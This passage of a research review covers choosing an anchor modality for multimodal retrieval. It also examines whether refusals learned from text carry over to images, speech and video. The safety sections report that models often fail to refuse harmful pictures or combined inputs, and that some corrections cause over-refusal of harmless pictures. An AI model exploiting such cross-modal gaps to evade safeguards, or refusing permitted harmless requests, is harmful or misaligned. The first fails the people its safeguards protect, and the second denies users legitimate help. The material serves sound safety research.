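In *Hypergraph-Regularized Gramian Volumes for Multimodal Retrieval*, Nag, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested GRAM and three related methods, PMRL, HyperGRAM and TRIANGLE, under the same conditions. HyperGRAM adds a volume in curved space. TRIANGLE, which comes from *A TRIANGLE Enables Multimodal Alignment Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2025), measures the area of the triangle between the tips of exactly three vectors. This avoids the problem with flat boxes, but the area is also zero whenever two of the vectors coincide, wherever the third points.

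The table shows how often the right item came first, in percent, when the models used both pictures and sound:

| Method | MSR-VTT, text to video | MSR-VTT, video to text | ActivityNet, text to video | ActivityNet, video to text | AudioCaps, text to sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIANGLE | 50.5 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 37.4 |
| PMRL | 50.9 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 48.6 | 34.4 |
| GRAM | 52.0 | 49.3 | 56.4 | 49.7 | 33.4 |
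| HyperGRAM | 51.7 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 50.9 | 32.4 |

No method scores highest on every benchmark. GRAM's 52.0 is lower than the 54.2 that Cicchetti and colleagues published, a larger gap than the spread between the methods in the same column. With 1,000 test clips, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the methods can't be ranked from the MSR-VTT results. TRIANGLE's lead on AudioCaps is more likely to be real.

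Nag and colleagues got larger gains by keeping GRAM's scoring rule but letting clips with similar captions influence one another's vectors during training. With subtitles included, retrieval accuracy on MSR-VTT rose from 51.8 to 55.8 percent for text to video, and from 50.1 to 58.1 percent for video to text. They trained each version only once, but the video-to-text gain is too large to dismiss. Their method also depends on language, since the captions determine which clips count as similar.

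*Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) matches text with an anchor computed from video and sound. It repeated training five times, which makes small differences easier to judge. Overall, its results were competitive with GRAM and TRIANGLE, but GRAM did significantly better on ActivityNet in both directions. When there are many modalities, the method needs less computation than GRAM, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of modalities, while GRAM's grows with the square.

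Every test in the table has text on one side, so these tests cannot measure how much a text anchor hurts performance at matching images with sounds, where LanguageBind did worst. They also compare ways of scoring alignment, so they don't show which modality should be the anchor.

Two other papers varied the anchor. *TextME* (2026) connected encoders to different anchor spaces using only text descriptions. On AudioCaps, two anchors taken from language models scored 16.20 and 15.35 percent, and anchors trained on several modalities scored between 14.54 and 15.91 percent. These ranges overlap, although the paper describes the language-model anchors as consistently better. CLIP was the stronger anchor for classifying sounds. *Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2025) tried each modality in turn as the anchor for classifiers that combine two. Video worked better on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions,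 and sound worked better on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of noisy activities. The better anchor was the modality that carried more of the information the task needed, which agrees with Jeong and colleagues' experiment on artificial data.

### Generative models with language at the centre

Builders of generative models make a similar choice when they decide which backbone all modalities feed into. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025) describes a model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B that takes in text, images, video and sound and produces text, speech and images. The paper's conceptual reason for starting from a language model is that language is a structured representation of the world and mediates between modalities. It also gives two practical reasons, which are that models built on language models train stably and extend easily to new uses.

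The first training stage changed only the connectors, which learned to map pictures and sounds into the language model's space from about 17 million images and 26 million audio clips with text. The audio connector turns each 30 seconds of sound into 200 tokens, which according to the paper is enough to keep tone and emotion as well as the words. Later stages also trained the backbone and gave it separate components for speech and vision, so the modalities do not share all their weights.

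The model also uses language to control its output. For speech, it writes the text and a description of the voice, and a separate speech module turns both into sound. For images, it produces special tokens that specify the task and summarise the desired picture, and a projector passes them to a frozen image generator. The picture summary consists of learned vectors rather than words, so even this language-centred model can pass on details that are hard to describe.

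Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni trained on about 75 billion tokens and beat Qwen2.5-Omni, which trained on 1.2 trillion, on more than 50 of 76 benchmarks. The approach looks efficient, but both models have a language model at their core, so the comparison can't show that language is the best centre. The advantage may come from the new architecture or better data. A fair test would need a similar model built around something other than language.

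Once other modalities are matched to language, text becomes an efficient source of training data. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to reason using text alone. This raised its average score on reasoning about sound and images to 2.02 points above that of a version trained on audio-visual examples, and took less computation. But the model's perception got worse, and the paper recommends a further round of training on a smaller set of real audio-visual data to maintain it.

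### Does a hub make language the right anchor?

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct support for this step in *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning*. They wanted to turn multimodal language models into encoders that produce one vector per input. They reasoned that if such a model already represents images and text in a shared space, contrastive training on text should improve its image vectors too.

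They took the language backbone out of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on about 276,000 sets of sentences. Each sentence had to end up close to one that follows from it and far from one that contradicts it. Then they put the backbone back and tested the model on images. For comparison, they trained another copy on 800,000 images with captions:

| Training | GPU hours | Average over six kinds of task | Document pages | Image classification |
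|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.9 | 28.8 | 47.0 |
| Images with captions | 550 | 50.0 | 44.9 | 38.9 |
| Text only | 9.3 | 72.0 | 67.5 | 53.9 |

Training without images improved a model's representations of images, at under 2 percent of the cost. *Vela* (2025) uses the same approach to improve the audio vectors of a voice model. These results are good evidence that the modalities share enough structure for training in one to benefit another.

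The average makes the effect on pictures look larger than it is. Several of the tasks use images of text, such as document pages or sentences rendered as pictures, and those improved most, while image classification rose by only 7 points. The comparison with caption training is also weak, because that training cut the model's score on finding images from multilingual text from 40.3 to 18.2, so the recipe probably damaged the model. Part of the improvement may come from vectors spreading out rather than from capturing meaning better. Before training, even unrelated inputs had very similar vectors, and an adjustment that spreads out the text vectors could also spread out those of other modalities.

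Language has two practical advantages whether or not models have a semantic hub. Captions are plentiful for images and video, and people can use words to search and check a space aligned with text.

The main problem with using a model's hub to choose the anchor modality is that the reasoning may be circular. Wu and colleagues' results for the mostly Chinese model Baichuan-2 suggest that a model's hub reflects its training, and adapted models start from a backbone trained on text. A language hub in an adapted model therefore shows that language can serve as the centre when a builder puts it there, but not that another centre would have been worse.

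A text anchor also limits what training can reward. Jeong and colleagues proved that the information an encoder shares with a frozen anchor cannot exceed what the anchor's own vectors contain. Suppose every scan in a collection has one of eight equally common captions. Each caption carries 3 bits, so matching scans with captions can reward an encoder for at most 3 bits per scan, however much detail the scan contains. The encoder may happen to keep more detail, but the loss does not penalize discarding it. Shahgir and colleagues found that vision-language models struggle to match things without names, which suggests that this limit matters in practice.

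That finding, like nearly all the evidence for a hub, comes from generative models and may not hold for contrastive encoders. A generative model's backbone receives many vectors for one image, which can carry information that no word expresses. A contrastive encoder compresses the whole image into a single vector and is trained only to match it with its paired input. Text is therefore probably a more restrictive anchor for a contrastive encoder than for a generative model. *CodeBind* (2026) tries to reduce this loss of information by representing what the modalities share separately from what is specific to each.

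### A procedure for choosing

The evidence supports deciding case by case. A builder can work through four questions:

1. Which real pairs exist? Count the examples that link each modality with text and with every other modality. Sensors that rarely record the same scene may have only captions in common, and then text is the natural link. *Unifying Heterogeneous Multi-Modal Remote Sensing Detection Via Language-Pivoted Pretraining* (2026) uses language in this way for different types of satellite and aerial images. If a sensor always records alongside a camera and its captions would have to come from another model, images are the safer link.
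2. Where does the backbone come from? With a pretrained language model, language is already at the centre, and the remaining decision is what to add. With encoders trained from scratch or a native model, the builder should measure how the modalities relate before assuming that text organises them.
3. What must survive? Collect pairs of inputs that differ only in a detail the product needs, and give someone only the anchor's version of each, such as the two captions. If that person cannot tell them apart, the anchor gives training no reason to keep the detail.
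4. Who has to inspect the result? If people need to search or audit the system in words, text has to be one of the aligned modalities. It does not have to be the anchor.

When the answers conflict, the builder can choose an anchor by running a small experiment: train two versions on the same data with different anchors, then test them on the pairs of modalities that users will compare. At least one test should use a pair that includes neither anchor, because a fixed anchor is most likely to fail there. Training directly on a neglected pair may also fix the problem with less work than changing the anchor.

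### Two examples

A captioning assistant describes photographs and short videos and answers questions about them. Millions of captions are available, the output is text, and the builder will almost certainly start from a pretrained language model, all of which favours training the other modalities to match language. The builder would train the connectors first and then the backbone, where updating only the middle layers may be enough.

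The main risk is losing details that captions omit. If users will ask about a speaker's mood, the training data needs recordings of the same words spoken in different tones. If they will ask which of two similar parts is damaged, the builder should add direct visual comparisons. If the assistant also has to find a sound that fits a picture, it should train on images paired with sounds, because LanguageBind did poorly without them.

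The other example is a tool that helps doctors find earlier patients whose scans resemble a new one. Written reports exist for most scans, so a text anchor would be easy to set up. But many reports contain little more than a note that the scan is normal or shows a mass, and doctors compare the images because two tumours with the same report can differ in texture and outline.

Here the scans should be the anchor, with different scans of the same patient as matching pairs. If several types of scan matter equally, the builder could use a computed centre or a joint measure instead. Reports can still be one of the aligned modalities, so that doctors can search by description and check why two cases came up together. *Trimodal Glioma Representation Alignment via Volumetric Contrastive Learning* (2026) provides some precedent for a medical anchor other than text. It used GRAM's volume to align three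 kinds of brain tumour data, with gene activity as the anchor.

Real patients often lack one of the scans, so the builder should test how a joint measure performs with missing scans before choosing one. When Nag and colleagues removed one modality from 90 percent of the clips in their video collections, GRAM's accuracy at finding the right text fell by 13.7 points on MSR-VTT and 22.5 points on VATEX. The tool also needs a test that a text-anchored system could not pass by matching reports. Given several patients with identical reports, the tool should rank first the patient with the most similar tumour, as judged by specialists.

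## Whether safe behaviour taught in text carries over to images and sound

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow certain values in its answers. Multimodal models usually inherit most of this behaviour from their language backbone, because harmful images and recordings are harder to collect than harmful text. If a request produces the same internal states whether a user types it, says it aloud or shows it in a picture, a refusal learned from text should apply to all three. Developers could then use text as the common reference for a model's behaviour as well as its representations.

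So far, refusals seem to carry over well to speech and to words printed in an image, but less reliably to pictures. They carry over worst when the inputs are harmful only in combination.

### Measuring transfer

A fair test gives a model the same request in each modality: typed, spoken, printed in an image, or depicted in a picture with a neutral question. Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart, because a model that refused every picture would otherwise look perfectly safe. One way to score the result is:

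transfer = (refusals of harmful requests − refusals of harmless requests, in the new modality) / (the same difference in text)

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful typed requests and 2 percent of harmless ones, a difference of 88 percentage points. If it refuses 60 percent of harmful pictures and 16 percent of harmless ones, the difference is 44 points and the transfer is 44/88, or 0.5. If it refuses 90 percent of harmful pictures but also 88 percent of harmless ones, the transfer is 2/88, or about 0.02. The prediction would succeed if the transfer were near 1 and fail if it were near 0.

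The model must also understand the input, since it can't refuse a danger it doesn't recognise. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) therefore calculates refusal rates only for inputs the model understood. Finally, the safety training must have used text alone. If developers also trained a released model on harmful images, its refusals of images would not be evidence of transfer.

### The same content in words and in pictures

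Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images of things such as guns, blood and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked three adapted models to describe the harmful content, giving them either the image or the caption. The table shows how often the models avoided a toxic response for guns, in percent:

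| Model | Backbone alone, caption | Multimodal model, caption | Multimodal model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5 | 39.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4 | 86.9 | 5.7 |

After vision was added, models still refused text almost as often as before, but they rarely refused images. The other categories showed the same pattern. Some of these refusals are of doubtful value, since the test also counts declining to describe a picture of a cigarette as a success, but this cannot explain such a large gap between text and images.

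Xu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to find where refusals of text begin, looking for the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. Blocking attention to the toxic words in the layers around that one reduced refusals more than blocking it elsewhere.

In the same layers, the hidden states for images and their captions had a lower cosine similarity than CLIP's embeddings of the same pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that images are poorly aligned with text in the layers that determine whether the model refuses. The comparison is weak because cosine similarities from two different models are not on the same scale. Comparing the matching pairs with non-matching pairs from the same layer would be more informative.

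Adding the average hidden state of the caption to the image positions increased refusals of harmful images, most of all in the layers where refusals of text begin. This shows that the backbone can still refuse when an image is present. However, the added vector contains the caption's harmful content as well as its text-like format. Adding the state of a harmless caption would help separate their effects.

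### Using text to guide the repair

Xu and colleagues then trained a model, called TGA, whose image states had to match the states of text. For each training image, they generated a caption and retrieved a related text from a large collection. The model received the retrieved text together with the image, and an extra loss compared their states with those of the caption at every layer:

loss = −cos(image, caption) + log [1 + exp(cos(retrieved text, caption) − cos(image, caption))]

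The loss falls as the image moves closer to its caption. Its second term penalises an image further from the caption than the retrieved text is. For example, if the image has a similarity of 0.3 with the caption and the retrieved text has 0.6, the loss is about 0.55. Raising the image's similarity to 0.7 lowers the loss to about −0.06.

The training included no examples of refusing harmful images. The table compares TGA with its backbone and with LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same backbone:

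| Content | Backbone, caption | LLaVA-1.6, image | TGA, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.5% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Knives | 45.9% | 1.2% | 29.4% |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2% | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| Pornography | 27.5% | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| Blood | 12.3% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

Across all seven categories, TGA's rate on images was 53 to 77 percent of the backbone's rate on captions, and its performance on general visual tasks did not suffer. Closer hidden states probably improved the transfer. TGA may also react to the retrieved text, since the collection included 5,000 toxic texts, but even without retrieved text it was safer than LLaVA-1.5, and giving LLaVA-1.5 the retrieved text did not help it much. Xu and colleagues did not report how often TGA refuses harmless pictures, so some of the gain could be general caution.

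### Safety training with text alone

An earlier study had suggested that no such repair was necessary. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) used unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted answers. The method updated only the language backbone, making harmful answers less likely and refusals of harmful prompts more likely, while keeping answers to ordinary prompts close to the originals.

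They compared this with training on images and text together. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 gave a harmful answer on two collections of harmful image–text prompts, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard:

| Training | First collection | Second collection | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning, text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, images and text (narrow dataset) | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 |
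| Fine-tuning, images and text (diverse dataset) | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 |

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that adding images to unlearning brings no benefit. But the only images in their image–text unlearning dataset were pictures of printed requests. With a more diverse dataset, ordinary fine-tuning on images and text came close to text unlearning on the first collection. As they suggest, the range of harms covered may therefore matter more than the modality.

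Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found a more serious problem with such tests. In most benchmarks, the typed question already reveals what is harmful about the picture, so a model could pass without using the picture. They ran a safety classifier on image–question pairs from four datasets, with and without the image. In VLSafe, for example, it classified 91.35 percent of the pairs as harmful, and for 91.08 percent it also classified the question alone as harmful.

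On benchmarks with this leakage, training LLaVA-1.5 on text worked about as well as training it on images and text. After fine-tuning on text, the model gave safe answers on 99.6 percent of VLSafe, compared with 99.9 percent for the best method that used images. Hu and colleagues then built 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question is harmless by itself. One pairs a question about getting "fast results with this equipment" with a picture of drugs and syringes. On these pairs, models trained on text did worse than those trained on images and text.

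Hu and colleagues also found that their model trained with text unlearning produced repetitive output and scored zero on two tests of general visual ability. Other forms of text training did not have this effect. Together, the two studies show that text training works on harmful text paired with a picture, which is a much easier case than a harmful picture.

### What triggers a refusal in newer models

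Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, came closer to testing the same request in each form. They took 472 harmful requests that models usually refuse as text and presented them to ten models as typed text, as text printed in an image, and as a picture. With an image, the typed question only asked for the steps of the activity shown. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models:

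| Model | Typed | Printed in an image | Shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

These models refuse harmful pictures far more often than the models Xu and colleagues tested, although the tasks differ. The improvement may come from better transfer or from safety training on images. Pictures are also less explicit than words, so a model that didn't refuse may not have recognised the activity.

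Li and colleagues then searched for individual neurons, single numbers inside the network, that contribute to refusals. They found 48 to 130 per model for text. When they set these neurons to their average values for safe requests, refusals of typed harmful requests fell by an average of 43 points, and refusals of harmful pictures with the neutral question fell by 20 points. A similar search using harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and removing those had no consistent effect on new pictures.

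The models therefore refuse pictures partly by using neurons that also help them refuse text. But these neurons may only help to produce the refusal, after other parts of the model have recognised the harm. In some of the models, removing them mainly removed standard phrases such as "I cannot". So a model could refuse text and pictures in the same way without representing harm in the same way for both.

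Li and colleagues also argue that text safety lies in about five directions of the hidden states, while visual safety needs at least 50. Their detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL support this less clearly. Removing five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, while removing a single visual direction lowered them by 30, more than half of the 53-point drop from removing 50. Visual refusals may be spread over more directions, but one of those directions has a large effect in this model.

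### Applying a refusal direction from text to pictures

If refusals of text and images share a direction, a direction found with text should be usable on images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, subtracted the average hidden state for accepted text requests from the average for refused ones. They then strengthened this direction while models captioned harmful and harmless pictures.

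In most layers, this made the models refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones. But they also refused many harmless ones, up to 96.4 percent in one layer of Gemma-3. The image inputs shared a large component that happened to point towards refusal.

An invented example shows the problem and the solution. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0), and let a harmless picture produce the state (6, 2) and a harmful one (8, 2). Both point strongly towards refusal. If pictures without any content have an average state of (7, 1), subtracting it gives (−1, 1) for the harmless picture and (1, 1) for the harmful one. Only the harmful picture now points towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this average from plain images in random colours, so they needed no harmful pictures. The table shows refusal rates before and after the full method, called MARS:

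| Model | Harmful pictures, before | After | Harmless pictures, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2 percent of harmless pictures. MARS also worsens some models' performance. Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning about images fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent, a drop that D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal.

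These results are good evidence that a direction learned from text can detect information about harm in image states. *MMAligner* (2026) similarly reports that the part of the hidden states where a model learned to separate safe from unsafe text still works with multimodal inputs. But the models rarely refused before the correction, which shows that they make little use of this information when they caption pictures. The modality gap may be one reason. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that adding even a blank image to a text request moved it into a different region of the hidden states.

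### Speech, video and several inputs at once

Safe behaviour taught in text should carry over most easily to spoken requests, because they contain the same words as typed ones. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested speech models on 22 tasks with matched text and audio, and found that the models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found only small differences in toxicity between answers to audio and answers to text. Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to audio, while Qwen2-Audio gave more toxic answers to text.

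*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) tracked a small Qwen2.5 model as it learned to process speech. Its safety score on harmful spoken requests rose from 77.5 percent after 2,000 training steps to 98.5 percent after 10,000, close to its 99.0 percent on typed ones. But at 2,000 steps, it answered spoken multiple-choice science questions no better than chance. A model may therefore score well on harmful spoken requests while its speech comprehension is still poor. Testing it on harmless spoken requests too would show whether it can tell the two kinds apart.

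Safe behaviour transfers much less well when the danger is in the sound rather than the words. If a child asks how to light a stove, for example, the transcript is harmless and only the voice reveals the risk. In *VoxSafeBench*, models often answered as usual when the risk came from the speaker or the surroundings. They also became less fair when a person's demographic group was audible instead of stated. This fairness result is one of the few about values other than refusal.

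There is little evidence for video and even less for sounds without speech. D'Incà and colleagues paired harmful video clips with harmless questions. On these pairs, MARS raised the refusal rate from 28.8 to 88.2 percent in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent in InternVL3.5.

Omni-modal models have the most trouble when they must combine inputs. *Omni-SafetyBench* tested eleven of them and found that they were safest with one modality, less safe with two, and least safe with all three. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 1,196 pairs of safe and unsafe scenarios. The models tended to focus too much on one worrying detail and raise false alarms about safe scenes, so training them to refuse more often would not solve the problem.

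### Harm detectors built on shared layers

A developer can also use the model's hidden states to detect harmful requests without changing how the model behaves. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) first looks for the layer where inputs with the same meaning are most alike. It gives each layer a U-Score, which is the same gap between matching and non-matching pairs that Wu and colleagues used in their similarity test.

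The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 for translations in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at layer 22 of 28 for images and captions in Molmo-7B, and at layer 21 of 32 for recordings and transcripts in LLaMA-Omni.

Verma and colleagues then averaged each prompt's hidden states at the chosen layer and trained a small network to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. They left the large model unchanged. Because it computes these states anyway, the extra work took about 0.04 seconds in their speed test, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard model.

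The detector carried over well between languages. Verma and colleagues trained it on about half of a set of 73 languages that included artificial codes such as shifted alphabets. On the remaining languages, it was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for the better of two competing guard models trained on the same languages. Accuracy also depended on the layer used. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, layer 57 averaged 73.4 percent, while three other layers averaged between 59.1 and 68.3 percent.

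Verma and colleagues trained a new detector for each modality, so their results for images and sound are not evidence of the same kind of transfer. They trained the image detector on about 3,000 harmful image–text pairs and 517 harmless ones. It caught 95.4 percent of harmful requests on average across six benchmarks, but these contain mostly harmful requests, so a detector that flagged almost everything would also do well. They trained the sound detector on their English training text converted to speech, and it caught 91.1 percent of requests in an existing set of harmful recordings.

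A direct test would be to train the detector on Molmo's layer 22 representations of text and apply it to pictures without further training. The results of D'Incà and colleagues suggest that this would first require subtracting the component that all images share.

A different system with the same name, *OmniGuard* (2025), is a separately trained guard model that reasons about text, images, video and audio before giving a verdict. It does not depend on the shared states of the model it protects, but it needs training data for each modality. *Omni-UBench* (2026) proposes a useful check for any such guard, which is to replace one input with a blank image or silence and see whether the verdict changes. A guard that uses only the text would fail this check whenever the harm is in the picture, because its verdict would stay the same when the picture was removed.

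### Text as the anchor of safety training

The main reasons to teach safety in text are that harmful text is easier to collect than harmful images or recordings, and that training is faster. Chakraborty and colleagues needed less than a sixth of the training time. People can also inspect text-like states more easily. Safe behaviour taught in text carries over only partly to images and sound, but a simple correction can strengthen the transfer. *One Anchor for All* (2026) uses one set of neurons to improve safety across both languages and modalities. It reports consistent gains in several models, but does not establish how these neurons work with the rest of the network.

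The main weakness is harm that arises only when inputs are combined. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, paired images and captions that were harmless separately but harmful together. Models described both parts correctly but often failed to connect them, and their verdicts changed little when the researchers altered the detail that made a pair harmful. A perfect match between image states and text states would not fix this, because each input is harmless by itself.

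Text may still be part of the solution. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied questions that are harmless alone but harmful when paired with an image. Models gave safe responses to these much less often than to openly unsafe text. Transferring the signal that unsafe text produces inside the model improved safety without changing the backbone. The model must still interpret the question and image together before the signal can help.

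Safe behaviour taught in text is also likely to carry over less well to content that has no name. Text examples can't easily teach a model to react to a dangerous visual detail that people rarely describe, and vision-language models struggle to compare things without names. This is an inference from tests on shapes and photographs that did not involve safety.

Safe behaviour taught in text might carry over even less well to images in natively multimodal models if their image states stay separate from text. Li and colleagues tested four models released as natively multimodal and found much the same pattern as in adapted models. But they did not test Chameleon or Emu3, where this separation is most pronounced, so it is unclear whether text training would carry over to images in models of that kind.

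A developer could reasonably begin with text, which covers many kinds of harm with little effort, and then add image and audio examples where the words alone are harmless. These examples should include safe counterparts, because results for both MARS and the omni-modal models show that unfamiliar inputs easily cause false alarms.

### Whose values carry over

Wu and colleagues caution that biases from a dominant language may carry over to other languages when a model processes them all through a shared space. This matters more for values than for translation. A word such as "chair" means much the same in most languages, but people disagree about what counts as an insult, a private matter or proper respect for parents. If a model learns these ideas from English examples, it may apply English-speaking norms to a question in Thai or a photograph taken in Nigeria.

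Better transfer would make this worse, because it would carry over mistaken judgements as well as correct ones. For example, Xu and colleagues included "insulting gesture" among the categories they tested, but a gesture can be rude in one country and friendly in another. A model that learned the category from English captions could refuse to describe an ordinary greeting.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models before and after safety training and found that the loss of performance differed between languages. Needless refusals explained only part of the loss. These results don't show that English values caused the difference. To test that, researchers could ask people from several countries to judge the same pictures and questions, then check whether the model's answers move closer to those of English speakers after safety training in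 English.
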